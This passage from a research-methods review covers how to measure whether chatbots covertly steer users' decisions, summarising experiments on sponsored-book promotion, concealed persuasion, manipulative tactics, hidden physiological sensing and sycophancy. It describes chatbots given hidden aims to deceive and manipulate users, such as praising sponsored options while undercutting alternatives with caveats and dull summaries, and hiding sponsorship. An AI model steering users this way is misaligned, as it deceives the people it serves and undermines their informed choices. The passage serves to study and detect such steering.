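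The main objection to the benchmark is that it compares only the results of a chat with the results of a fair process, and a chatbot could produce the same shift through false urgency or flattery. Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge that similar shifts can come about in different ways, and they advise against training chatbots to match the polls. A correlation also doesn't measure the size of the shifts, so a chatbot that doubled every change would score the same. To judge the process, a researcher has to read the transcripts and trace the reasons.

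The standard can also be challenged. Somebody has to choose the experts and write the briefing materials, and those choices can't be free of bias. Deliberative polls come from Western liberal democracy, and all the data here are American. Polls also go out of date, which is why the researchers left out immigration. Finally, a chatbot might give users information that the poll's participants didn't have, and it would then score worse on the benchmark for informing people better.

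The experiment may also make chatbots look more balanced than they are in ordinary use. According to the supplement to *DeliberationBench*, participants received an editable opening message that asked the chatbot to act as a discussion partner and help them explore their own views. Someone who just asks which policy is best might get a more one-sided conversation.

No deliberative poll exists for one woman's choice between buying and renting a home. A study could create a similar standard by giving another group of participants balanced written information and an hour with two independent advisers, one arguing for each option. If the chatbot moved people towards buying and the advisers did not, researchers would have reason to examine the chatbot's replies. But giving both options equal time can mislead people when one is clearly better. If the woman is certain to move within a year and buying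 would cost far more than she could gain, a good adviser would tell her to rent.

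## Testing whether users notice

Listeners can lose track of a question within minutes. In *The Artful Dodger*, Rogers and Norton (2011) showed 333 people a four-minute mock political debate. The second speaker's answer was about universal health care in every version, but some viewers heard him asked about health care and others heard him asked about illegal drug use. Afterwards, viewers picked the subject of the question he was asked from a list of four.

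When he had answered the actual question, 85% picked correctly, compared with 45% when he had dodged it. Another 40% of those who heard the dodge thought the question had been about health care. His answer was clearly about health care, since 94% of 48 other people who read it matched it to a question on that topic.

Recall after the dodge depended on what viewers were watching for:

| Instructions to viewers | Recalled the question after a dodge |
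|---|---|
| Pay attention | 39% |
| Attend to how you feel about the speakers | 25% |
| Attend to whether the speakers answer their questions | 69% |

Viewers who were judging the speakers as people did no better than chance, which was 25%. In later experiments, people detected more dodges when the question stayed visible during the answer. They also rated a speaker more highly for a fluent answer to a similar question than for a halting answer to the question asked.

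Chatbots write fluently, and a reply about mortgages is close in subject to a question about buying or renting. The woman with the flat may remember her question better than these viewers did, because it is her own. But even if she remembers it, she may not notice that the chatbot has stopped answering it. Researchers therefore have to ask her about steering, but they should wait until the chat is over, because participants who know what to look for will notice more than ordinary users would.

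### How to ask about steering

Researchers can reduce the risk of prompting false reports by starting with open questions, moving on to specific ones, and only then asking users to identify what the chatbot favoured. Each question should appear after the user has answered the one before, with no way back. For the flat, the questions might be:

| Stage | Questions | What the answers measure |
|---|---|---|
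| Open | How did the conversation go? What do you think the chatbot was trying to do? | Suspicions she raises herself |
| Specific | Did the chatbot favour any option, or play any down? | Suspicions she reports when prompted |
| Identification | Which one: buying, renting, or moving in with a friend? How did it do this? | Whether her suspicion is correct |

These questions should come after the ratings, choices and lists of reasons, because a user who starts to suspect the chatbot may change her other answers.

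An open question can undercount the users who noticed steering, since someone who noticed the run of mortgage questions may not think it worth mentioning. A specific question can overcount them, as someone who noticed nothing may say yes because that seems to be the expected answer. The share of steering that counts as "unnoticed" therefore depends on the stage of questioning, and a study should report the share for each stage.

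*Do We Notice when Communication Goes Awry?* (Galantucci and Roberts, 2014) tested whether people notice when their conversations are secretly mixed up. Pairs of students discussed a cartoon by text message for 15 minutes. Four times, for 30 seconds each, the software connected each student to someone from another pair, who was discussing a different cartoon. The researchers then asked each student increasingly specific questions, starting with "How did you find the conversation today?" and later asking whether they had noticed anything unusual. Only the last question revealed that some people had received strangers' messages, and it offered the student $3 for correctly guessing whether they were one of them.

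In the first experiment, 11 of 19 students (58%) guessed that they were, and in a second, with a less restrictive task, 10 of 15 did (67%). Outside judges who read the transcripts from the first experiment recognised 19 of the 20 mixed-up ones. Readers who are looking for a fault can easily find what participants missed, so raters who see steering in a transcript can't assume that the user saw it too.

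### Hits, false alarms and sensitivity

Galantucci and Roberts also ran each experiment with ten new students and no mixing. Four of the ten in the first experiment and two of the ten in the second still guessed that they had received strangers' messages, perhaps because people in experiments often expect a trick.

A *hit* is a report of steering from someone whose chatbot was steering, and a *false alarm* is a report from someone whose chatbot was not. If H is the hit rate and F the false-alarm rate, then *sensitivity*, written d′ and pronounced "d prime", is

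d′ = z(H) − z(F)

The function z converts a share into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. For example, z(0.50) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. A d′ of 0 means that people with a steering chatbot report steering no more often than people without one. For the two experiments with mixed-up conversations:

- First experiment: z(0.58) − z(0.40) = 0.20 + 0.25 = 0.45
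- Second experiment: z(0.67) − z(0.20) = 0.43 + 0.84 = 1.27

The hit rates were similar, but sensitivity was almost three times as high in the second experiment. Both sensitivity estimates are very uncertain because so few people had unmixed conversations. Their 95% confidence intervals are about −0.5 to 1.4 and 0.2 to 2.4. Galantucci and Roberts also excluded six students with contradictory answers from the mixed groups but counted everyone in the other groups. Including those six gives sensitivities of 0.51 and 1.37.

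Suppose 40% of the people who use the mortgage chatbot say that it favoured buying. If 40% of a control arm say the same about a chatbot without the closing questions, d′ is 0 and the reports are no evidence that anyone noticed. If only 10% of the control arm say so, d′ is 1.03. Asking users a more leading question might raise the two rates to 64% and 25%, but d′ would still be 1.03. The main advantage of d′ over the hit rate is that it doesn't rise merely because people become more willing to say yes.

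The calculation assumes that suspicion follows a bell curve of the same width in both arms. Like an average effect, d′ describes a group and can't identify which users noticed. A rate of exactly 0 or 100% makes z infinite, so researchers usually add half a report to each count before calculating the rates.

### Secretly sponsored books

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) reports a much larger test of whether users notice steering. In the study, 2,012 regular e-book readers each chose one title from a catalogue of 5,495, expecting to receive it afterward. A random fifth of the books each person saw were secretly "sponsored", so people had no reason to prefer them apart from the promotion.

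There were five arms. The chatbots ran on five leading models from different companies, and the results did not differ significantly between models.

| Arm | How it promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Reported any bias | Detection score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search | Listed them first on a search page | 22.4% | 11.7% | 2.9% |
| Chat, placement only | Showed them first, with neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 10.7% | 3.6% |
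| Persuasion | Chatbot urged people to choose them | 61.2% | 22.3% | 17.9% |
| Persuasion with labels | The same, with a warning beforehand and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 39.9% | 35.1% |
| Concealed persuasion | Chatbot urged people subtly, so as not to raise suspicion | 40.7% | 14.6% | 9.5% |

After choosing, participants answered yes or no to whether they had noticed any bias in the recommendations. Those who said yes then picked out the books that the chatbot or search page had seemed to favour. The detection score is the share of those picks that were sponsored, counting people who reported no bias as zero. A score of 17.9% is the 22.3% of participants who reported bias multiplied by the 80.1% of their picks that were correct, so it isn't the percentage of people who detected the steering.

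Switching from a search page to a chatbot made little difference by itself. Instructing the chatbot to persuade people more than doubled the share who chose a sponsored book. Telling it to hide its efforts as well reduced those choices by about a third and roughly halved the detection score. Even with concealed persuasion, the share choosing a sponsored book was 13.8 percentage points higher than with the chatbot that only placed those books first. The chatbot in the ordinary persuasion arm was also told never to mention sponsorship, so it wasn't open about its aim either.

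The effect of the labels was small and uncertain. Sponsored choices were 5.7 points lower with the labels, but the confidence interval runs from 15.2 points lower to 3.8 points higher. The labelled and concealed arms ran about two weeks after the other three, with newly recruited participants, so the study did not randomly assign people between the two sets of arms.

The results from the labelled arm also cast doubt on the question about bias. Everyone in that arm had read a warning that the chatbot would promote some books, yet 60% reported no bias. Salvi and colleagues suggest that people noticed the labels without connecting them to the chatbot's advice. They may instead have recognised the promotion but thought of it as expected advertising rather than "bias". If so, some people in the other arms who reported no bias may also have noticed the steering. It would have been clearer to ask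 whether the chatbot was trying to get them to choose particular books.

#### The missing false-alarm rate

Every arm promoted some books, so the study didn't measure how often people report bias when there is none. The closest substitute is the chatbot that placed promoted books first but did nothing else to promote them. Using the 10.7% rate at which its users reported bias as the false-alarm rate gives a d′ of about 0.48 for persuasion, 0.99 for persuasion with labels and 0.19 for concealed persuasion.

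These figures are probably too low, because some of the 10.7% may have noticed that the first book always got the best position. Of the books they picked, 37.6% were sponsored, which is more than the 20% expected from guessing but still suggests that many of their reports were false alarms. Before shopping, participants in every arm also rated how worried they were about AI systems influencing their decisions, which may have made them more suspicious.

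The follow-up question about which books the chatbot favoured showed that some people could see through the concealment, which the yes-or-no answers alone would have missed. The share of people reporting bias was not significantly higher with the concealing chatbot than with the one that only placed books first (14.6% against 10.7%). Detection scores were significantly higher (9.5% against 3.6%), because people who suspected the concealing chatbot correctly identified the favoured books 68% of the time.

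A future study could cheaply measure the false-alarm rate by adding an arm in which the software marks a random fifth of the books as sponsored but neither the placement nor the chatbot favours them. Any reports of bias in that arm would be false alarms about the promotion, and the share of sponsored books among people's picks would show how well people do by guessing.

### Steering by underselling the alternatives

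To find out how the chatbots had persuaded people, Salvi and colleagues had three language models label the book descriptions, and counted a tactic as present only if all three agreed. In the ordinary persuasion arm, superlatives and emotional language were 96 percentage points more common in descriptions of sponsored books than in those of other books. In descriptions of the other books, caveats and warnings were 55 points more common, and flat summaries that gave no reason for interest were 42 points more common. One example of a flat summary in the labelling guide is "A collection of cosmic horror short stories."

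These two ways of underselling the alternatives predicted choices better than any kind of praise. Compared with equal treatment, warning only about unsponsored books was associated with a 20.9-point higher chance of choosing a sponsored one. The increase was 18.9 points for flat descriptions of unsponsored books and 11.8 points for linking a sponsored book to the reader's tastes. Superlatives had no significant association with choices, but almost every sponsored book got them, so there was little variation to study. The chatbots chose their tactics during each conversation, so they may have used different tactics with people who were already easy to persuade.

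The concealing chatbots used most of these tactics less. The gap in flat descriptions shrank from 42 points to 8, partly because they had instructions to keep descriptions similar in length. The gap in caveats fell only from 55 points to 38. A caveat about a single book's pacing looks like honest advice, so a reader has no reason to object to it.

If the chatbot described renting in one dull but accurate sentence, the woman with the flat might truthfully say afterwards that it never pushed her to buy. So the specific questions should mention options the chatbot played down or left out, as well as those it favoured.

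### Noticing in other experiments

People noticed steering far more often in an earlier experiment with only two books. In *Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection* (Werner, Soraperra and colleagues, 2024), 528 people in the UK spent up to ten minutes asking a GPT-4 chatbot about two Haruki Murakami novels. The chatbot subtly promoted *Norwegian Wood* to a random half of them and *Kafka on the Shore* to the rest. In a hypothetical purchase, people were about 36 percentage points more likely to choose a given book when the chatbot promoted it than when it promoted the other one.

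Participants then said whether the chatbot had tried to influence them and, if so, towards which book. They earned £2 for getting both answers right. About 61% said the chatbot had tried to influence them, and 96.3% of these named the correct book. If guessers picked the correct book half the time, about 7% of those who said yes were guessing.

The instructions had already told participants that the chatbot served a seller who preferred to sell some books over others. After reading that, many people might have said yes even about a neutral chatbot, especially with money at stake. Werner and colleagues didn't include a neutral chatbot because they reasoned that its effect on choices would fall between those of the other two. They may be right about choices, but without a neutral chatbot they couldn't measure the false-alarm rate. Naming the right book is better evidence, though participants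 could have worked out the answer when asked, by recalling which novel the chatbot had mentioned more.

The steering also worked on people who noticed it. Werner and colleagues found signs of a stronger effect among people who didn't (p = 0.09), but this comparison can be misleading because people may notice steering more easily when the chatbot promotes the book they don't want. The group that didn't notice would then include many people who already preferred the promoted book, and their choices would look like the result of steering.

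One experiment did have a neutral chatbot, but the researchers didn't ask participants about hidden motives. Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, had 233 people discuss hypothetical purchases or emotional problems with one of three chatbots. Each scenario had one good option and three harmful ones. The neutral chatbot served the user's interests, the second had a hidden aim of promoting a harmful option, and the third had the same aim and a set of psychological tactics to choose from. The researchers counted the participants who mentioned a hidden motive unprompted.

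| Chatbot | Mentioned a hidden motive, purchases | Mentioned a hidden motive, emotional problems | Moved to a harmful option, emotional problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0% | 2.5% | 12.8% |
| Hidden aim | 13.2% | 8.1% | 42.3% |
| Hidden aim and tactics | 28.9% | 9.7% | 41.5% |

About 60% of purchase decisions moved to a harmful option with either manipulative chatbot. The figure for the neutral chatbot was much lower, though the paper gives it as 28.3% in the results and 35.8% in the abstract.

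False alarms and hits were both rare because nobody raised the subject, so these percentages are a minimum. The differences for emotional problems were not statistically significant. For purchases, the tactics were associated with more suspicion but not with more harmful choices, so a chatbot that arouses more suspicion doesn't necessarily have a larger effect.

Sabour and colleagues also infer that most people were unaware of the manipulation from the fact that 76% to 87% found the manipulative chatbots helpful. This is weak evidence, because people can find a salesperson helpful while knowing that the salesperson works on commission.

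#### An interface that marks manipulative tactics

Software might help people notice steering that they can't spot by themselves. Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, tested an interface called DISARM on 488 Americans who asked a chatbot for advice. The chatbot secretly tried to move everyone towards a harmful belief, such as favouring high-risk financial decisions. After its third reply, a random half of the participants saw a notice that the chatbot could be manipulative. From then on, they saw tags under manipulative replies and could open a reply to see the manipulative phrase, how it might influence them and what hidden aim it might serve.

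People without the tags moved an average of 15.3 points towards the chatbot's belief on a scale from 0 to 100, compared with 3.3 points for people with the tags. After adjusting for differences between topics, the gap was 12.1 points (confidence interval 7.9 to 16.3). People with the tags also rated the advice as more biased (5.55 versus 4.30 on a 7-point scale).

This effect is much larger than that of the "Sponsored" labels. The tags may have worked better because they explained what was wrong with particular sentences, whereas the labels only marked a book as sponsored. But the two experiments differed in other ways, including what they measured. People who had read that the chatbot was trying to change their belief may also have reported less change to avoid looking gullible.

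Noticing did not always lead to resistance. Of the messages from people shown the tags, 40.5% showed no resistance and 4.6% challenged the chatbot's motives. Expressing doubt or unease more often was reliably associated with moving less towards the chatbot's belief (correlation −0.22), but challenging its motives more often was not (−0.08). The tags lowered people's opinion of the chatbot's ethics by 0.85 SD, but their intention to act on its advice by only 0.52 SD.

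DISARM took its tags from the chatbot's own plan, which named the tactic before each reply and wouldn't be available in ordinary use. When two of the researchers tried to identify tactics from the text of 100 replies, they agreed only moderately (kappa between 0.35 and 0.49), and a language model hardly agreed with them (0.01 to 0.11). A version that relied on the text would therefore tag many innocent replies. Both arms used the manipulative chatbot, so the experiment didn't test whether tags would make people distrust honest advice. Researchers could test this by showing some people a neutral chatbot's replies with false tags.

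Before revealing the hidden aim, Smith and colleagues also asked participants what they thought the chatbot was trying to achieve. This is a good open question, but it came after one about whether the advice was biased towards a particular conclusion, which could have made participants more suspicious. The paper doesn't report their answers.

The four experiments measured noticing so differently that their figures can't be ranked:

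| Experiment | How people could report steering | Result with a steering chatbot | Arm without steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salvi and colleagues | Yes or no, then which books | 22.3% said yes, or 14.6% with concealment | None |
| Werner and colleagues | Yes or no, then which book, for £2 | 61% said yes | None |
| Sabour and colleagues | Only by bringing it up themselves | 8.1% to 28.9% mentioned a hidden motive | 0% and 2.5% |
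| Smith and colleagues | Rating of bias from 1 to 7 | Average of 4.30 without tags, 5.55 with them | None |

### Whether approval after disclosure makes steering acceptable

A user who learns how a chatbot steered her may still stand by her choice, which could be taken as a sign that the steering didn't wrong her. To test whether participants would stand by their choices, Salvi and colleagues let them keep their book or take $1 instead. They then revealed which books were sponsored and what the experiment was about, and offered the same choice again.

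| Arm | Kept the book before disclosure | Kept it afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Search | 33.1% | 31.8% |
| Chat, placement only | 30.3% | 27.0% |
| Persuasion | 37.6% | 32.4% |
| Persuasion with labels | 38.8% | 33.8% |
| Concealed persuasion | 38.2% | 33.0% |

Before disclosure, the arms did not differ significantly. Afterwards, the share of people keeping their book fell by about 5 percentage points in all three persuasion arms and by 3 in the chat with placement only. The small fall in the search arm was not significant. In the ordinary persuasion arm, 26 people (about 17% of those who had first kept their book) gave it up, compared with 10 (about 8%) in the search arm. Salvi and colleagues conclude that the chatbots produced genuine conviction, because most people who had kept their book still wanted it after learning about the persuasion.

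Participants could keep this book or take a dollar. Someone who kept a sponsored book valued it at more than $1, but she might have preferred one of the other four if the chatbot had described them fairly. Disclosure told her which books were sponsored but didn't give her fairer descriptions. Most people in every arm had also taken the money at the first offer, so only a minority showed approval in this sense. The figures also include people who chose unsponsored books, who had less reason to change their minds.

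Giving up the book doesn't show that the steering was harmful either. Some people may have been annoyed at being deceived and rejected a book they would have enjoyed. In the chat with placement only, 14 people gave theirs up even though the chatbot had described every book neutrally. The labelled arm is harder to interpret. Its participants already knew the chatbot would promote some books, yet the fall was as large as in the other persuasion arms. They may have ignored the labels, or they may have reacted to learning that the experiment was about persuasion.

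A stronger test would let people choose again from all the books after reading balanced descriptions. A random half would first learn about the sponsorship, and the other half would show how much the new descriptions alone change people's choices. If the share choosing sponsored books stayed near 61%, the preferences the chatbot created would have survived a fair comparison. If it fell towards 20%, people had been approving of a choice they would not have made with better information.

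Even a preference that survives doesn't show whether the method was acceptable. If a chatbot invents a deadline to hurry someone into buying a flat, Akbulut and colleagues would count this as a process harm even if she comes to love the flat. The steering may have caused her approval, since she judges the flat by the reasons the chatbot gave her. She could also be glad she bought it and still reasonably object that the chatbot should have told her what renting would cost.

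## Control groups and comparison conditions

Studies measure steering by comparing two conditions, so the choice of control can change a study's conclusion. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) asked 1,510 Americans to make ten decisions each, such as how much of $3 to send to a stranger. Participants first said which way they were leaning. Before each final choice, they were randomly assigned to have no chat, talk to an ordinary chatbot, or talk to one told to make them feel confident in their leaning.

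Both chatbots favoured arguments for whatever the user was leaning towards, the more sycophantic one about twice as strongly. Yet the ordinary chatbot brought people with opposite leanings 0.22 SD closer together than they were with no chat, while the more sycophantic one left the gap about the same. Without the no-chat group, the study would have shown that extra sycophancy keeps people further apart, but not that the ordinary chatbot was changing their choices too. If the study had compared only the more sycophantic chatbot with no chat, researchers might have concluded that sycophancy makes no difference.

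### What each control rules out

Here is what each comparison would show if the woman with the flat leaned further towards buying after her chat:

| Comparison | Explanation it rules out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| No conversation | People's answers would have changed anyway | Whether steering, new information or time to think made the difference |
| Unrelated conversation | Talking to any chatbot would have changed them | Whether thinking about housing was enough |
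| Static text | Reading the same arguments would have worked as well | Which feature of the conversation mattered |
| Web search | Looking things up would have worked as well | Whether the search results favoured one option |
| Unmodified chatbot | The chatbot's usual behaviour explains the change | How much the usual behaviour steers people |
| Mirror-image arms, one favouring buying and the other renting | Any conversation about flats moves people the same way | Whether both chatbots had an effect or only one |
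| Randomly chosen target | The promoted option was more attractive to begin with | Which part of the promotion worked |

A control arm without a conversation measures how much people's answers change between two surveys anyway. In Frantzi and colleagues' experiment on feminism, people in the control arm only recorded their views, and their ratings barely changed, with a correlation of 0.94 between before and after.

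Having the control group talk to a chatbot about an unrelated topic controls for the novelty or tedium of talking to one. Control participants discussed travel in *DeliberationBench* and a neutral, non-political topic in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026). But a participant deciding whether to buy a flat might lean further towards buying just because she has spent ten minutes thinking about flats, and comparing her with a control group that talked about travel can't rule that out.

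A static-text control gives the comparison group something to read on the same subject. Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, had 200 US adults write advice for people facing real dilemmas. Some first talked to ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, which were instructed to support the participant's thinking without recommending anything. The others read a fixed list of considerations compiled from the same three models. Compared with the readers, people who had chatted gave more weight to personal interests relative to social ones, by 0.37 to 0.51 SD depending on the model. The difference had almost disappeared by the next dilemma, which everyone handled without AI.

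None of these chatbots had a side to argue, so a chatbot without instructions to steer isn't necessarily neutral. However, the readers couldn't reply to their text, so the shift may have come either from what the chatbots emphasised or from the activity of conversing.

The same problem affects any comparison with an unmodified chatbot. Suppose the ordinary chatbot moves people 5 points towards buying and the version with closing questions moves them 8. Comparing the two gives an effect of 3 points and misses the 5 that come from the ordinary chatbot. In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots*, 31% of people changed their opinion with a balanced chatbot and 33% with one that always agreed with them. Without a no-chatbot arm, these results can't show whether the two chatbots had no effect or similar effects.

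A web search arm isn't necessarily neutral either. The search page that Salvi and colleagues used as a comparison listed the sponsored books first.

When a study compares two chatbots with opposite biases, any effect they share cancels out, so the comparison doesn't show how far each one moved people. If people's leaning towards buying averages 57 with a chatbot that favours buying and 49 with one that favours renting, the gap is 8 points, or an average push of 4 points per chatbot. If a control group averages 50, the first chatbot moved people 7 points towards buying and the second moved them only 1 point towards renting.

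Two chatbots given opposite instructions may not behave symmetrically. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) told a chatbot to argue for or against a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. In tests of their first draft, the chatbot mentioned the policy in 8 of 40 conversations when told to support it and 2 of 40 when told to oppose it. They then wrote both instructions from one template, which narrowed the gap to 30% of test conversations when supporting the policy and 23% when opposing it. But over the eight weeks of the experiment, people averaged 3.0 conversations that mentioned the policy if their chatbot supported it and 1.8 if it opposed it. Researchers therefore need to measure what each chatbot did before treating two arms as equal and opposite.

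If there are many options, chance can pick the one to promote, as it did for Salvi and colleagues' sponsored books.

### Manipulative chatbots compared with one-sided cards

Akbulut and colleagues used static text as the control in nine studies with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. The studies covered public policy, investments and health supplements in each country. Participants rated their view from 0 to 100, learned more about the subject, and rated it again. About a third talked to Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal of moving them towards one option and instructions to use manipulative tactics. Another third talked to the same model with the same hidden goal, but it was told not to deceive them and had no instructions to use manipulative tactics. The rest, the control group, turned over cards with text that also favoured one option.

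The researchers counted two kinds of change. People who started on the opposite side *switched* if they moved to the promoted side. People who were neutral or already agreed *strengthened* their view if they moved at least half the remaining distance to the end of the scale.

The results are odds ratios, where 1 means no difference from the policy cards. With the cards, 174 people switched and 379 didn't, so the odds of switching were 174/379 = 0.46. With the model that had only a hidden goal, the odds were 232/276 = 0.84, which gives an odds ratio of 0.84/0.46 = 1.83.

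| Subject and change | Cards | Hidden goal only (odds ratio) | Told to manipulate (odds ratio) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy, switched | 31% | 46% (1.83) | 49% (2.10) |
| Policy, strengthened | 47% | 55% (1.39) | 56% (1.46) |
| Investments, switched | 35% | 62% (3.05) | 65% (3.44) |
| Investments, strengthened | 17% | 42% (3.53) | 49% (4.76) |
| Supplements, switched | 46% | 41% (0.79) | 55% (1.42) |
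| Supplements, strengthened | 58% | 50% (0.73) | 59% (1.04) |

Effects on behaviour were smaller. About 34% of people who read the policy cards agreed to sign a petition, compared with 39% and 40% of those who talked to the two versions of the model. Donations did not differ significantly. In the investment studies, 52% of the card readers invested part of a bonus in their chosen strategy, compared with 60% and 62% of those who talked to the two versions. Neither version had a significant effect on behaviour in the health studies.

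#### Manipulative tactics and changed minds

Akbulut and colleagues used a language model to check the replies about public policy for eight manipulative tactics, including appeals to fear, appeals to guilt and false urgency. At least one tactic appeared in 30.3% of replies from the model told to manipulate and 8.8% of those from the model with only a hidden goal. But the two versions did not differ significantly on any of the four policy outcomes.

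This doesn't show that they were equally effective. The share of people who switched sides differed by about 3.5 percentage points, with a confidence interval of roughly 6 points either way, so the extra tactics could have switched nearly 10 more people in every 100. In the health studies, the model told to manipulate changed significantly more views on both measures, but the researchers counted tactics only in the policy conversations.

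People were less likely to change their views in conversations where the model appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to do so when it disparaged a group or cast doubt on the people and institutions around them. These links may not be causal, because a model might appeal to guilt only when someone is already resisting. The model used to label these tactics correctly labelled 95% of clear examples, but only 57% of a set chosen to include many borderline ones.

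#### How the cards affected the results

The cards strengthened the views of 58% of people in the health studies but only 17% in the investment studies, which explains some of the differences between topics. The health cards may have been more convincing because they looked like customer reviews, while the investment cards looked like analysts' opinions. If the health cards had strengthened the views of only 17% of people, the 59% in the last row of the table would have given an odds ratio of about 7 instead of 1.04.

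An odds ratio of 0.73 means that fewer people strengthened their views about supplements with the chatbot than with the cards, not that the chatbot weakened those views. A fourth arm with balanced cards would have shown how far the chatbot and the one-sided cards each moved people.

The comparison between countries has a similar limit. People in India differed significantly from those in the UK or US in 22 of 24 tests. But the researchers combined all three arms for these tests, so the results show that people in different countries changed their views or acted at different rates, not that the chatbot's effect differed.

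### Matching the number of turns

A chatbot that ends its replies with questions tends to have longer conversations, so length itself might explain a difference between arms. Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When Users Change Their Minds*, separated length from content in a test of whether outdated requests affect a language model's answers. A simulated user gave the model 125 tasks, such as writing code or querying a database, in three ways:

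| How the user gave the task | Average score, from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|
| Complete, in one turn | 0.778 |
| Complete in the first turn, then more turns confirming that nothing had changed | 0.734 |
| Over the same number of turns, with requirements added, replaced and withdrawn | 0.469 |

The second row is a *turn-matched control*. Extra turns alone lowered the model's score by 0.044 points, and the changing request lowered it by another 0.265, so length alone can't explain most of the fall. But the model also received the whole task at once in the control, so some of the 0.265 points may reflect the difficulty of piecing together a request that arrives bit by bit, rather than the effect of changes of mind.

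The results also differed by task, which the average doesn't show. On database queries, the model scored 0.952 with or without the extra turns and 0.571 when the request changed. On maths problems, its score fell from 0.952 to 0.667 with the extra turns, and changing the request did not lower it further. These figures are rough, with only 21 tasks of each type, but the extra turns seem to account for the whole loss in maths and none of the loss in database queries.

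A turn-matched control for the mortgage chatbot could end every reply with an even-handed question, such as whether the user wants to hear more about buying or renting. Researchers should set the number of turns in advance. If they compare only conversations that lasted six turns, they lose the benefit of random assignment, because people who stay for six turns of mortgage questions may have been more interested in buying from the start. But setting the length can hide part of the effect if a chatbot steers people partly by keeping them talking. Researchers could measure that part by adding another pair of arms in which users stop when they like.

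### Participants who guess the hypothesis

People who work out what a study is testing may give the answers they think the researchers want. *Can Humans Detect AI?* (2026) describes two precautions for an experiment on writing with AI. The recruitment notice described the study as research on "how people use AI writing tools", which was true but broader than the hypothesis. At the end, participants wrote what they thought the study was about, so the researcher could filter out those who had guessed the hypothesis.

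Excluding participants who guess correctly can itself bias the results. A chatbot that steers users gives them more to notice, so more people will probably guess correctly in that arm. Removing them leaves that arm with less observant participants, who may also be easier to steer. It is safer to keep everyone in the main analysis and then check whether the result changes without those who guessed correctly.

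Participants who guess a study's hypothesis may affect its results less than researchers fear. *Can Humans Detect AI?* cites a 2019 test by Mummolo and Peterson, with more than 12,000 participants, in which telling people the hypothesis did not change the effects. Telling them about the chatbot's intention is a different matter. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), an experiment with 1,500 people, telling participants that the chatbot intended to persuade them reduced its effect. Participants in another arm saw only a label and banner about AI, which helps to separate the effect of knowing the chatbot's intention from the effect of seeing any notice.

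A consent form or early survey question that hints at a hidden motive could make steering look weaker than it is in ordinary use. Giving both groups the same hint keeps the comparison fair but doesn't remove this problem.

### Order effects and hidden sensing

If each participant uses both versions of a chatbot, differences between people don't affect the comparison. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), 53 people each had four conversations with a chatbot told to shift their moral judgements and four with a control chatbot. Their judgements changed only with the persuasive chatbot. But earlier conversations can affect later ones in this design, because participants may become tired or suspicious, or apply an argument from one conversation to the next.

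*Sensed but Not Told* (Wei, Qu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a chatbot is more persuasive when it secretly receives data about the user's body. Twenty-four people wearing virtual reality headsets each had four spoken conversations with GPT-4 Turbo, which argued against opinions they held. In two of the conversations, the chatbot received their heart rate and pupil size and had instructions to adapt its tone. The experimenter told participants about the sensing after the second conversation. The pairs of conversations before and after this disclosure each included one with sensing and one without, in an order that varied between people.

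While the sensing was secret, participants rated the chatbot's persuasiveness at 3.75 out of 7 with sensing and 2.33 without it, a difference of 1.42 points (interval 0.66 to 2.17). Adjusting for order reduced the difference only to 1.34. After the disclosure, the difference was 0.33 points, and the interval included zero.

Disclosure always came halfway through, because people can't forget what they have learned, so the results don't establish that disclosure itself protected people. Average ratings were 2.84 and 3.24 in the first two conversations, then 1.96 and 2.12 in the last two. The sudden drop fits an effect of disclosure better than gradual tiredness, but anything else about the break between the halves could have contributed. Wei and colleagues say that separating these explanations would require telling some participants and not others.

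People's opinions moved towards the chatbot's view in 25 of 47 conversations with sensing and 12 of 46 without, and the disclosure had no clear effect on this. Their ratings of persuasiveness followed a different pattern.

The control conversations lacked both the bodily data and the instructions to adapt, so the study can't show which of these made the chatbot more persuasive. A preliminary test suggests the chatbot's style depended on having both. Judges saw the chatbot adapting to the user's emotions in 251 of 252 judgements when it had both, 38 when it had only the instructions, and 7 when it had only the data. A third version of the chatbot, with the same instructions but someone else's heart rate, would test whether the data have to be accurate.

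The decision about the flat suits this design poorly because the woman can consider it for the first time only once. Participants could instead discuss several decisions in random order, as in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment.

### Unequal dropout and model updates

Random assignment makes arms comparable at the start, but the people who leave can make them different by the end. Suppose each arm has 100 people whose leaning towards buying averages 50, and the chatbot has no effect. If the mortgage questions annoy 20 people who lean towards renting, with an average of 30, and they quit, the remaining 80 average

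(100 × 50 − 20 × 30) / 80 = 55

The chatbot now seems to have moved people 5 points towards buying. To avoid this bias, researchers should ask everyone for a final rating, including those who abandon the chat, and analyse people in the arm they started in. In each arm of Velez and colleagues' experiment, 81.2% or 81.3% of people answered the final survey. Different kinds of people can leave each arm even when the rates are equal, so the researchers also compared the backgrounds of those who stayed and found no significant difference between arms.

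The chatbot can also change during a study, because companies update their models. If all arms run at the same time, an update affects all of them and can't by itself create a difference between them. The risk is greater when arms run weeks apart, as some of Salvi and colleagues' did. Researchers can also use a fixed version of a model, record its name for every conversation, and repeat the comparison with another model. Conlon and Schwardmann randomly assigned each chat to GPT-5.2 or the older GPT-4o and found that their main result did not depend on which model people used.

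Researchers sometimes need to change an experiment after it has started. When too few conversations touched on the economy, Velez and colleagues added a news story and topic suggestions to the platform in every arm and left the chatbot's persuasive instruction unchanged. This kept the comparison fair, but it changed what the study measured, because the new features gave the persuasive chatbot more chances to persuade users.

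### Preregistration

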